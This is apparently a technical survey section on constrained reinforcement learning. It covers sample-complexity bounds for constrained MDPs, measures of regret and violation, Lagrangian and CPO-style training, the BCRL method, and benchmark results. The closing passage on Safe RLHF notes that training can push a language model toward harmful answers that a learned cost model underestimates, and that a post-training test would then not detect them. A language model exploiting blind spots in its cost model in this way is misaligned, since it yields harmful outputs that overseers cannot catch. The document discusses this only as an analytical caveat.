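Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, learn from a simulator, and Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, learn online. Both assume one constraint and known rewards and costs, so only the transitions are unknown. Their algorithms combine an estimated model with the price updates of dual descent:

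1. **Estimate the model.** The estimated probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is the share of trials of a in s that led to s′.
2. **Add optimism.** The online learner raises each reward and lowers each cost by a bonus. After n trials, the bonus is roughly √(v/n) + H/n, where v is the variance of the value of the next state. Rarely tried actions therefore look rewarding and cheap, which encourages the learner to try them. The simulator version skips this step because it samples every state and action equally often.
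3. **Shift the budget.** For relaxed feasibility, the learner plans with a looser budget, B′ = B + τ. For strict feasibility, it plans with a tighter one, B′ = B − Δ.
4. **Update the policy.** The learner finds the best response to the current price λ in the estimated model.
5. **Update the price.** It adjusts λ as in dual descent, using the policy's estimated cost and the shifted budget B′, and rounds the result to a grid between 0 and an upper limit.
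6. **Average.** It repeats steps 4 and 5 many times and mixes the resulting policies. The online learner then plays one episode with this mixture and returns to step 1 with the new data. At the end, it returns a mixture of the policies from all episodes.

Solving the estimated problem exactly by linear programming instead would produce a policy that depends on all the data at once, and simple error bounds apply only to policies chosen independently of the data. When the Lagrange multipliers are restricted to a grid, the proof has to cover only finitely many unconstrained problems. Vaswani and colleagues also add a tiny random amount to every reward, which makes exact ties between actions unlikely.

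The online learner re-estimates its model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it uses at most about 9,000 models in 4 million episodes.

### How many samples each goal takes

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the two algorithms need the following numbers of samples:

| Goal | Simulator samples, discounted problem | Online episodes, finite horizon |
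|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | SAH³ / ε² |
| Strict | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) |

In discounted problems, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon, so the two columns have the same form. The relaxed bounds match known lower bounds for learning without a budget, so a learner that may exceed its budget slightly needs no more samples, up to logarithmic factors, than an unconstrained one.

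Strict feasibility is harder for any algorithm. Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their strict result, using a family of problems that differ in a single transition probability. The learner must check every state and action to find out which problem it faces. Liu, Li and Yang extend this lower bound to online learning, because a simulator can generate the episodes that any online learner needs.

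For 10 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and a horizon of 10 (or γ = 0.9), the formulas give:

| Goal | Samples or episodes | At one real episode per second | At a million simulator samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 4 million | 46 days | 4 seconds |
| Strict, ζ = 1 | 400 million | 13 years | 7 minutes |
| Strict, ζ = 0.1 | 40 billion | 1,300 years | 11 hours |
| Strict, ζ = 0.01 | 4 trillion | 127,000 years | 46 days |

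These numbers are useful for comparing the goals, but not for predicting how long a particular learner would take. The constants and logarithms in the published simulator proof multiply even the relaxed count by more than 100,000. But the bounds cover the worst case, and many problems are easier.

With a simulator, computation can become a bigger obstacle than sampling. The number of price updates needed for strict feasibility grows as 1/ζ⁴, from about 10¹² at ζ = 0.1 to about 10¹⁶ at ζ = 0.01. Even if each update took only 400 elementary steps, 10¹⁶ updates would take over a century at a billion steps per second.

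The learner doesn't need to know ζ in advance. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra samples. For ζ = 0.01, this is 400 million samples, a small addition to the 4 trillion.

### Why a small Slater constant is expensive

To guarantee strict feasibility, the learner has to tighten the budget by at least its possible error in estimating costs. Let Δ be this reduction. As shown earlier, mixing in the lowest-cost policy with probability Δ/ζ is enough to meet the tighter budget, so the loss of reward is at most (Δ/ζ)·H if each step earns between 0 and 1. To keep this loss below ε/2, the learner chooses

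Δ = ζε / (2H)

Under strict feasibility, the learner has to estimate costs to within about ζε/H, whereas relaxed feasibility only requires an accuracy of about ε. Since the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, strict feasibility requires about (H/ζ)² times as many samples, which is the gap between the relaxed and strict bounds. With H = 10, this factor is 10,000 for ζ = 0.1 and a million for ζ = 0.01.

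Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the lower bound with a choice between two actions. Written in terms of costs, one action earns 10 and costs B + ζ, while the other earns nothing and costs B − ζ. The best policy plays each half the time and earns 5. Suppose the learner's data cannot rule out that the cheap action costs 0.01 more than it really does. To be safe, the learner has to assume the higher cost and play the cheap action more often:

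| ζ | Probability of the cheap action | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the possible error is as large as the margin, so the lower-cost action might use the whole budget. The learner can therefore never risk the other action.

Under relaxed feasibility, the learner avoids this problem by loosening the budget by τ = ε/2. Some policy then meets the loosened budget with a margin of at least ε/2, even if ζ is 0, so the Lagrange multiplier λ is at most 2H/ε.

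For constraints on long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the budget by εζ/32 and again obtains a sample bound that grows as 1/(ε²ζ²).

### Linear models

All these counts grow with the number of states, which makes them impractical for large environments. In July 2025, Liu, Yang and Vaswani gave sample bounds for linear models, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear functions of d known features of each state and action. The learner only needs to query the simulator at about d well-chosen combinations of state and action, because it can use their features to infer what happens at the others.

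The bounds are d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples for relaxed feasibility and d²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. With d = 20 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, relaxed feasibility takes about 400 million samples, regardless of the number of states. The earlier formula gives 400 billion for a million states and 4 actions. The relaxed bound exceeds the known lower bound by at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. For strict feasibility, the dependence on d, ε and ζ is also conjectured to be the best possible.

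Their framework works with any method that finds and evaluates policies for ordinary Markov decision processes. If both steps have an error of at most f, the returned policy satisfies

- relaxed: reward loss of at most 4f, overspend of at most 6f
- strict: reward loss of at most 16f/(ζ(1 − γ)), no overspend

The strict version also requires f ≤ ζ/6. With f = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the relaxed policy loses at most 0.004 in reward. The bound on the strict policy's loss is 1.6 when ζ = 0.1 and 16 when ζ = 0.01. The bound of 16 guarantees nothing because no policy's reward can exceed 10.

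### Violations that cancel

An online learner incurs real costs while it learns, so researchers also measure its performance along the way. Its regret is the reward it loses over K episodes compared with always playing the best feasible policy:

regret = Σₖ [ V\* − V(πₖ) ]

They add up violations in two main ways:

- with cancellation: max(0, Σₖ [ C(πₖ) − B ])
- hard violation: Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − B)

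With cancellation, an episode below the budget can offset one above it. Hard violation counts only the excesses.

The earlier one-step example with a budget of 1 shows how much the two measures of violation can differ. Dual descent ends up alternating between fast and slow, so its episodes alternately cost 2 and 0. After 1,000 such episodes, the hard violation is 500, but the weaker measure, which allows cancellation, is 0. The average reward is 2, which equals V\*, so the regret is also 0.

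The online algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang relies on cancellation to reach strict feasibility. Leaving out planning errors, its total violation is at most about

√(SAH³K) − KΔ

The first term accounts for overspending due to estimation errors, and the second is the saving from the tighter budget. After enough episodes, the saving is larger, so the average cost is at most B. The returned mixture is therefore feasible, though some of its K policies may not be.

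A bound on hard violation limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by a given amount. If the hard violation over a million episodes is at most 1,000, at most 10,000 of them can exceed the budget by 0.1 or more. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the share of such episodes falls to zero for an algorithm that updates a policy and a Lagrange multiplier together, and reports that no earlier algorithm of this type had such a guarantee. Efroni and colleagues had already achieved a hard violation that grows as √K, up to logarithmic factors, by solving linear programs.

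Even hard violation lets low-cost steps offset high-cost ones within an episode, because it uses each policy's total expected cost. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by limiting the mean cost of each step separately. The learner may exceed these limits while exploring, but the sum of the excesses must grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

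### Costs that change between episodes

Rewards and costs may also change from one episode to the next, for example when traffic or energy prices change. In the adversarial setting, they can change arbitrarily, as if an opponent chose them. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) prove in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* that both regret and violation can stay within order √K over K episodes for linear models, even if episodes under budget do not offset violations in others. The best earlier algorithm for linear models with adversarial rewards achieved order K^(3/4), and only for costs drawn from a fixed distribution. For a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^(3/4) is about 32,000.

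The earlier algorithm slightly perturbed its policy after each update to keep the penalty weight under control, but this made its policies too complicated for tight error bounds. Yu and colleagues do not perturb the policy and instead stabilise the penalty weight directly. The weight grows exponentially with the accumulated excess cost, and they subtract a small amount from this total after every episode. For hard violation, they add only positive estimated excesses to this total and apply the penalty only in episodes where the estimated cost is over the budget.

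The result makes several assumptions:

- the features are known, and the unknown transition probabilities stay the same
- after each episode, the learner sees the rewards and costs of all actions, including those it did not take
- some policy meets the budget in every episode, and regret compares the learner with the best such policy

The third assumption matters because no algorithm can always keep both regret and violation small when regret is measured against a policy that only has to meet the budget on average over all episodes. The result does not require a positive Slater constant. This is consistent with the lower bound for strict feasibility, because the result allows the learner to violate the budget by a total of order √K.

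The full bound is also much larger than √K:

√(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K) + d³H⁴

With 10 features, 10 steps and a million episodes, the bound is about 14 million, even without constants and logarithms. The learner can lose at most 10 per episode, or 10 million in total, so the bound guarantees nothing. At 100 million episodes, the bound is about 5 percent of the maximum possible loss.

### Noisy cost readings

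Learners often measure costs imprecisely, for instance with a faulty fuel gauge. In *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, Aggarwal (2026) proves limits on what any algorithm can achieve in this case. The paper studies general online learning, without states or transitions. In each round, the learner picks an action from a fixed set, incurs a loss and gets a noisy reading of how far it is over or under the cost limit.

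Aggarwal measures overspending by "budget violation", the largest net overspend over any stretch of consecutive rounds. If rounds alternate between 1 under the limit and 1 over it, the budget violation is 1. If 500 rounds that are each 1 under the limit come before 500 that are each 1 over it, the budget violation is 500, even though the net overspend across all 1,000 rounds is 0. This is the right measure for a battery because it equals the capacity needed to cover every shortfall when savings recharge the battery until it is full.

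Let R be the regret and W the budget violation that an algorithm guarantees over K rounds. If the readings have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

R ≥ (K/4) · e^(−4W²/(σ²K))

With a million rounds and σ = 1, this gives:

| Guaranteed budget violation | Regret is at least |
|---|---|
| 500 | 92,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 1,500 | 31 |

The proof uses two versions of a problem whose limits differ by a small constant. In one version the most rewarding action is always permitted, while in the other any move away from the least rewarding action overspends slightly. For a guarantee of 1,000, the versions differ by 0.002 per round, while the average of a million readings has a standard error of 0.001. The learner is therefore unsure much of the time which version it faces, and risks either losing reward or overspending.

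In general, an algorithm that keeps regret within order √K must allow a budget violation of order σ√(K log K). Limiting the violation to order √K makes regret grow linearly in K. Aggarwal also gives an algorithm that achieves √K regret with √(K log K) violation, so noise increases the violation by only a logarithmic factor when savings can offset overspending.

Noisy readings of the limit can make it impossible to guarantee both low regret and low hard violation. Suppose the limit is always ½, but each reading is off by ½ in a random direction, so the learner sees either 0 or 1. These readings look the same as exact readings of a limit that randomly switches between 0 and 1. If the learner keeps its cost well below ½, it loses reward in the first case. Otherwise, it often breaks the limit in the second. Over a million rounds, either its regret or its hard violation must be at least about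 167,000 in one of the two cases.

The budget-violation result also holds for constrained Markov decision processes, since both versions of the problem in its proof fit a process with one state, one step and two actions. The hard-violation result is consistent with the √K bounds above. When costs come from a fixed distribution, hard violation depends only on their means, which a learner can estimate by averaging. When costs change arbitrarily, Yu and colleagues assume that the learner sees them exactly after each episode. Aggarwal's result shows that this assumption cannot simply be dropped, because with noisy observations a learner may be unable to distinguish changing limits from fixed ones.

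### Learning without violations

A learner without prior knowledge cannot avoid all violations, because it may have to try an unsafe action to find out that the action is unsafe. Algorithms that stay within budget throughout training therefore start from a known safe policy. Let ζ₀ be the margin by which this policy is known to stay below the budget. This margin is at most ζ and may be much smaller.

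*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. The learner plays the safe policy until a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls to the midpoint between its true cost and the budget B, or below. It then uses linear programming to choose the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most B. With high probability, every policy it plays has an expected cost within the budget, though individual runs can still exceed it.

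The price is higher regret. For many episodes, the bound is about

H³ · √(S³AK) / ζ₀

This bound is H/ζ₀ times the comparable one for algorithms that are allowed to exceed the budget by a total of order √K. With H = 10 steps and ζ₀ = 0.1, the factor is 100.

Another approach is to decide at random before each episode whether to play the safe policy or a new one. Suppose the safe policy costs at most β and the learner knows only that the new policy costs at most w, which is above B. Playing the safe policy with probability

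(w − B) / (w − β)

keeps the expected cost within B. With B = 1, w = 2 and β = 0.9, the learner plays the safe policy in 91 percent of episodes and tests the new one in 9 percent. If the safe policy costs only 0.5, it can test the new one in a third of episodes. The guarantee averages over this random choice, so in an episode where the learner tests the new policy, the expected cost may be as high as 2.

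Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use the same rule to find a better safe policy first. Their learner computes an optimistic estimate of ζ and a pessimistic estimate of the tested policy's margin. When the margin estimate is at least half the estimate of ζ, the policy's true margin is at least ζ/2, and the learner uses that policy as the new safe policy. Rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but costs must come from a fixed distribution.

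Considering only the number of episodes and the margins, the regret falls from √K/ζ₀ to

√K/ζ + 1/(ζ₀ζ)

With a million episodes, ζ = 1 and ζ₀ = 0.01, this is a drop from 100,000 to 1,100. If the known policy already has the largest margin, there is nothing to gain. The omitted factors are large, however. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the search for a better safe policy may take about 400 million episodes under the bound.

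Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays within budget in every episode can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors. The second term arises because a learner that must stay within budget gathers information slowly. In their example, two actions have low losses, but the learner does not know which is safe. Until it finds out, it can play them with a total probability of only about ζ₀/ζ. Each play of one of these actions provides information in proportion to ζ², so each episode provides about ζ₀ζ, and the learner needs about 1/(ζ₀ζ) episodes to tell the actions apart.

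Without a known safe policy, the learner can still keep its total violation below a bound that does not grow with the number of episodes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues achieve this by planning with a tighter budget at first and gradually restoring it. The learner only needs to know a cost below the budget B that some policy achieves, but the guarantee lets episodes under budget offset episodes over it. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 0.1 between that cost and B, the bound is at least 40 billion, up to constant factors. Since a policy can exceed the budget by at most 10 per episode, the bound has no effect for about the first 4 billion episodes.

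## Cost budgets in neural-network training

A simulated four-legged robot can have 32 continuous state variables, too many for a table of states, so researchers use a neural network instead. The network takes the current state as input and outputs action probabilities, and training adjusts its parameters to earn more reward. Most of this work uses an expectation constraint, which requires the mean cost to be at or below the budget. The usual training methods aim to satisfy this constraint but are not guaranteed to.

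### What remains of the proofs

The duality gap is zero for continuous states only if the policy can be any function of the state, and a network of fixed size can represent only some of these functions. The average of two such networks' occupancy measures may be one that no network of that size can produce, so the proof fails and the duality gap can be nonzero. Training also improves the parameters in small steps and may stop at a network that is not the best response to the current Lagrange multiplier. No proof rules this out for the networks described below.

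A second network, the cost critic, learns from sampled runs to estimate future cost. The tabular sample bounds depend on the number of visits to each state, but a robot with continuous sensors may never encounter the same state twice, so these bounds do not limit the critic's error.

Even a perfect estimate of the cost may not measure all the harm. The tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot problems, assign costs for touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe region, and exceeding a speed limit. A robot can keep its mean cost below 25 and still do damage that none of these rules covers.

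### Training with a price on cost

Lagrangian training combines dual descent with a policy gradient. The agent plays a batch of runs and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average in that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. With a budget, the agent also estimates a cost advantage and combines the two:

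advantage = A_r(s, a) − λ · A_c(s, a)

Dual descent adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ after each batch. PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty weighted by λ to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method that discourages large policy changes in a single update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this addition takes little code but that training can oscillate.

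One cause is that the objective is linear in the Lagrange multiplier λ. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy with mean cost C and budget B, λ appears only in the term λ(B − C). The value of λ that minimises this term is 0 when C is below B and as large as possible when C is above B, so it jumps between extremes even if C is known exactly. Small updates to λ avoid such jumps but react late. Starting from 0, λ begins to rise only after the policy has exceeded the budget. It then keeps rising until the cost is back within budget, by which time it may be too high.

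In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) describe a four-legged robot that earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe area. Under dual descent, the robot roughly met its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then spiked because λ was still too low to enforce the limit on a running robot. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks, but the robot could lose much of the reward.

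A PID controller, a standard device in engineering, responds faster. It sets the price from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K_P · current excess + K_I · accumulated excess + K_D · recent rise in cost)

Dual descent adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using only the accumulated excess cost. PID control also has a derivative term, which can raise the multiplier while the cost is still below the budget but climbing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises both rules with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation. In eight tasks, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that PID control and a related method partly reduced the fluctuations but often lowered the final return.

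No controller can correct for a cost critic that is badly wrong. In one run described in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), the critic predicted a cost of about −800, although the possible range was 0 to 100, and the reward collapsed. Training favours actions with a low predicted cost, including those whose cost the critic underestimates. Forcing the predictions to be at least 0 stopped the runaway predictions, but a critic can still underestimate costs within the possible range, for example by predicting 5 when the true cost is 50.

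### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues' method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), computes a new price for every update instead of adjusting the old one. From the current policy πₖ, it moves to the policy π that solves

maximise E[ A_r(s, a) ]

subject to

- cost: C(πₖ) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ B
- trust region: mean KL divergence between π and πₖ ≤ ρ

The averages use actions from the new policy but states from the old one, so the agent can estimate them from runs it has already completed. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. Keeping the divergence below ρ ensures that the new policy visits roughly the same states as the old one.

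The new policy's true cost can still exceed B because it visits somewhat different states. Let M be the new policy's largest mean cost advantage in any state, ignoring its sign. The proof bounds the error in three steps:

1. Using the old states instead of the new ones changes the cost by at most M / (1 − γ) times the difference between the two distributions of visited states.
2. That difference is at most 2γ / (1 − γ) times the average difference in action probabilities, because one changed action can affect every later state.
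3. The average difference in action probabilities is at most √(ρ/2), by a standard inequality.

Multiplying these together gives

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ B + √(2ρ) · γ · M / (1 − γ)²

The bound does not grow from one update to the next, because each update starts from the current policy's actual cost. But it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.01 and M = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound excludes no policy. Reducing the excess to 1 would require a ρ about 20,000 times smaller. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every change in the visited states leads to the states where the error is largest.

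Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps the policy within budget if it starts there, but they expected its steps to be too small for practical use. The looser bound applies only to an exact solution of the problem above, whereas the program they ran treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters and estimates everything from samples. If the policy ends up so far over budget that no nearby policy appears feasible, the program takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

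In Achiam and colleagues' 2017 tests, CPO kept the mean cost close to the limit in every task, while dual descent often over- or under-corrected. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and most of the measured costs included an added safety term. Fixed penalties did worse. For the running robot, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to huge costs, and a penalty of 5 led to a policy that earned no reward.

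### Giving the network the remaining budget

Like the planners for anytime budgets, a network can track spending. It takes the remaining budget as an extra input, without rounding. *Saute RL* (2022) is an early example for almost-sure constraints. Each cost reduces the remaining budget, and a penalty applies once the budget has run out. Because training runs can start with different budgets, a single network learns a policy for all of them.

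The method does not prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduces them by changing the starting budget as training proceeds, using either a controller or a learned rule.

The almost-sure guarantee weakens in practice because the penalty has to be finite. A planner can assign −∞ to every state with an exhausted budget, but a network cannot learn from infinite values. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, varied the penalty in a task where a robot moves between goals and avoids hazards. With a budget of 25 and three seeds (independent training runs), the results were:

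| Penalty | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 92.8 |
| 20 | −11.2 | 12.2 |

The smaller penalties did not enforce the budget, and the largest left the robot worse off than if it had earned nothing.

### A budget rule with equal slack

Under an expectation constraint, each next state needs its own budget. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, published in March 2026 and called BCRL, sets these budgets with the fixed rule mentioned earlier:

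b′ = V_c(s′) + (b − Q_c(s, a)) / γ

V_c and Q_c are again the lowest expected costs from a state and after an action. The slack in a state is the amount by which its budget exceeds the lowest achievable cost. Subtracting V_c(s′) from both sides gives the slack in the next state:

b′ − V_c(s′) = (b − Q_c(s, a)) / γ

The right-hand side does not depend on s′, so every next state gets the same slack. The rule also uses exactly the available budget on average. By definition, Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ·E[V_c(s′)], so

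c(s, a) + γ·E[b′] = c(s, a) + γ·E[V_c(s′)] + b − Q_c(s, a) = b

Suppose an action costs 1 and leads with equal probability to two states whose lowest future costs are 0 and 4, with γ = 0.9 and a budget of 3.7. Then Q_c = 1 + 0.9·2 = 2.8, so the current slack is 3.7 − 2.8 = 0.9. Dividing this by γ gives each next state a slack of 1, so their budgets are 1 and 5. These average 3, which meets the original budget exactly because 1 + 0.9·3 = 3.7. Subtracting the action's cost from the budget and dividing by γ would instead give both states (3.7 − 1)/0.9 = 3, which is less than the 4 that the second state needs.

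*Beyond Hard Constraints* proves that a policy stays within its expected budget if it only takes actions with Q_c(s, a) ≤ b. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If the cost over h steps from each next state is at most b′, the cost over h + 1 steps is at most c(s, a) + γ·E[b′] = b. The converse fails in random environments, where the rule excludes some feasible policies that need unequal slack.

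The equality also requires exact cost estimates. If the networks' estimates are V̂ and Q̂, the left-hand side becomes b + e, where

e = c(s, a) + γ·E[V̂(s′)] − Q̂(s, a)

When e is positive, the rule allocates more budget than is available. Over a run, the expected overspend can reach the discounted sum of these errors. For example, with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 at every step can produce an expected overspend of 10.

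#### Learning from recorded data

BCRL is an offline method, which means that it learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and never tries an action in the environment. It works as follows:

1. It trains the cost critics on the recorded costs, ignoring reward.
2. For each recorded step, it draws a random budget between the estimated Q_c(s, a) and the maximum, and computes the next budget with the rule above. Every recorded action is therefore permitted under the budget attached to it.
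3. It trains reward critics on these steps, with the budget as an extra input.
4. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high reward advantage.

This procedure has no Lagrange multiplier that could oscillate. However, the trained policy can still take actions with Q_c(s, a) > b. The proof assumes that it never does, whereas the method relies on the policy staying close to the data.

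The tests also used a different budget rule from the one in the proof. At step t of a run with H steps, the agent computed

b = (B − cost so far) / (H − t) · (1 − γ^(H − t)) / (1 − γ)

This formula spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps and converts it to a discounted total. With B = 40, H = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the agent starts with b = 4. Halfway through, b rises to 6 if the agent has used 10 of its budget, or falls to 2 if it has used 30. Recalculating b is a sensible way to correct errors during a run, but the theorem does not cover it.

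#### Results on 38 tasks

The experiments covered 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 8 similar tasks from Bullet Safety Gym and 9 driving tasks from MetaDrive. Each task used three seeds, 20 test runs and three budgets, which were 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the others. The four main competing methods can also adapt to different budgets. CDT uses a transformer, CAPS switches between several policies according to the remaining budget, and CCAC and LSPC use generative models.

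In the table, a cost of 1 equals the budget, and rewards are scaled using the lowest and highest returns for each task.

| Method | Tasks with mean cost within budget | Safety-Gymnasium reward / cost | Bullet reward / cost | MetaDrive reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 38 | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| CAPS | 34 | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 22 | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
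| CDT | 21 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| LSPC | 20 | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |

BCRL was the only method whose mean cost was within budget on every task. On 16 of the tasks, it also had the highest reward among the methods that stayed within budget. Its training took 7 to 18 minutes per task on average, compared with two to three hours for some competitors.

These means hide some large budget violations. On one task, BCRL's normalised cost had a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 2.10. Numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so some results must have been well over budget.

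The outcome also depends on tuning. On a task where a ball has to move fast, changing one setting of the cost critic from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the cost from 0.07 to 3.09 times the budget. Stopping the critic's training early had a similar effect on a driving-in-circles task, where the cost was 2.79 times the budget after 20 percent of the training and 0.50 times after all of it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* calls the effect of a poorer critic minor, which is fair for some of the six tasks tested but not for the driving task.

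A further test used about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The cost counted moments when the ship came within 555 metres of another vessel. Human captains spent 30 percent of the time this close, compared with 26 percent for BCRL and 23 percent for CAPS. However, CAPS reached its destination in only 73 percent of runs, compared with 88 percent for BCRL. The cost is a rough measure of danger, since ships can pass within 555 metres without imminent risk of collision.

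### How often trained policies exceed the budget

Tomilin and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of reinforcement-learning agents. They trained each method on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost budget of 25, ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. The table shows the number of combinations of task and difficulty level in which the final mean cost was 25 or more.

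| Method | Treatment of cost | Over budget, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | price based on accumulated excess | 1 |
| FOCOPS | trust region with a price | 4 |
| PPO-PID | price set by a PID controller | 5 |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 7 |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 10 |
| PPO-Cost | fixed penalty | 12 |
| PPO-Sauté | remaining budget as an input | 18 |
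| PPO | ignores cost | 21 |

The first five methods went over budget in 27 of 120 cases, and in 20 of these the excess was at most 2. One would expect small excesses from methods that steer the mean cost towards the budget from both sides. The worst case was CRPO on a humanoid running task, with a cost of 36.3.

PPO-Lagrangian's good record of staying within budget is partly due to leaving budget unused. On the second level of the goal-seeking task, its cost was only 7.3 and its reward was 16.7, while FOCOPS had a cost of 24.6 and a reward of 73.3. Reward comparisons also depend heavily on tuning. On a block-pushing task, tightening PPO's limit on policy changes raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, while their costs stayed close to 25.

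A method's final cost does not show whether it exceeded the budget during training, or by how much. All four methods that Tomilin and colleagues examined on the easiest humanoid running task finished within the budget, but three exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess over training was larger than the budget. PID control had a smaller excess than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded the budget, even though it finished over budget more often.

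Mean costs also hide individual runs that go far over budget. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian on a task from Bullet Safety Gym, with three seeds, two training lengths and 200 test runs for each trained policy. The policies exceeded the budget in 20.8 percent of runs. In 13.2 percent of runs, or almost two thirds of the violations, the cost was more than four times the budget. Adding a safety signal from a vision-language model gave no detectable improvement.

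*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used a limit of 25 and found that most algorithms did not consistently stay within it, because training oscillated near the limit. The paper's method did better but still exceeded the limit on the same Bullet task.

Older benchmark scores are mainly of historical interest. Safety Gym (2019) and Safety-Gymnasium (2023) made PPO-Lagrangian a standard baseline, but their simulators are slow, so repeating an experiment with many seeds takes a long time. Tomilin and colleagues measured how uncertain their own results would be with fewer seeds. The 95 percent confidence interval averaged ±40 percent of the mean with three seeds and ±22 percent with five. On two tasks, the results from three seeds happened to be close together, which made them look more certain than they were.

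### Harm budgets for language models

Developers can train a language model with the same kind of constraint, using human judgements to define the cost. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels, so that unsafe answers tend to get positive costs and safe answers negative ones. They then used a Lagrangian version of PPO to maximise the mean reward while keeping the mean cost below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to their test prompts had fallen from 53 percent to about 2.5 percent.

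The budget in such training limits the average cost of answers, but does not directly limit the number of harmful ones. With a limit of 0, nine safe answers with a cost of −1 each can offset one harmful answer with a cost of 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu et al., 2025) adds a statistical test after training, and proves that a model whose mean cost exceeds the limit passes with at most a chosen probability. But the test relies on the learned cost model. If annotators overlook a type of harm, or the cost model underestimates it in unfamiliar answers, training can push the language model towards those answers and the test will not detect the harm.
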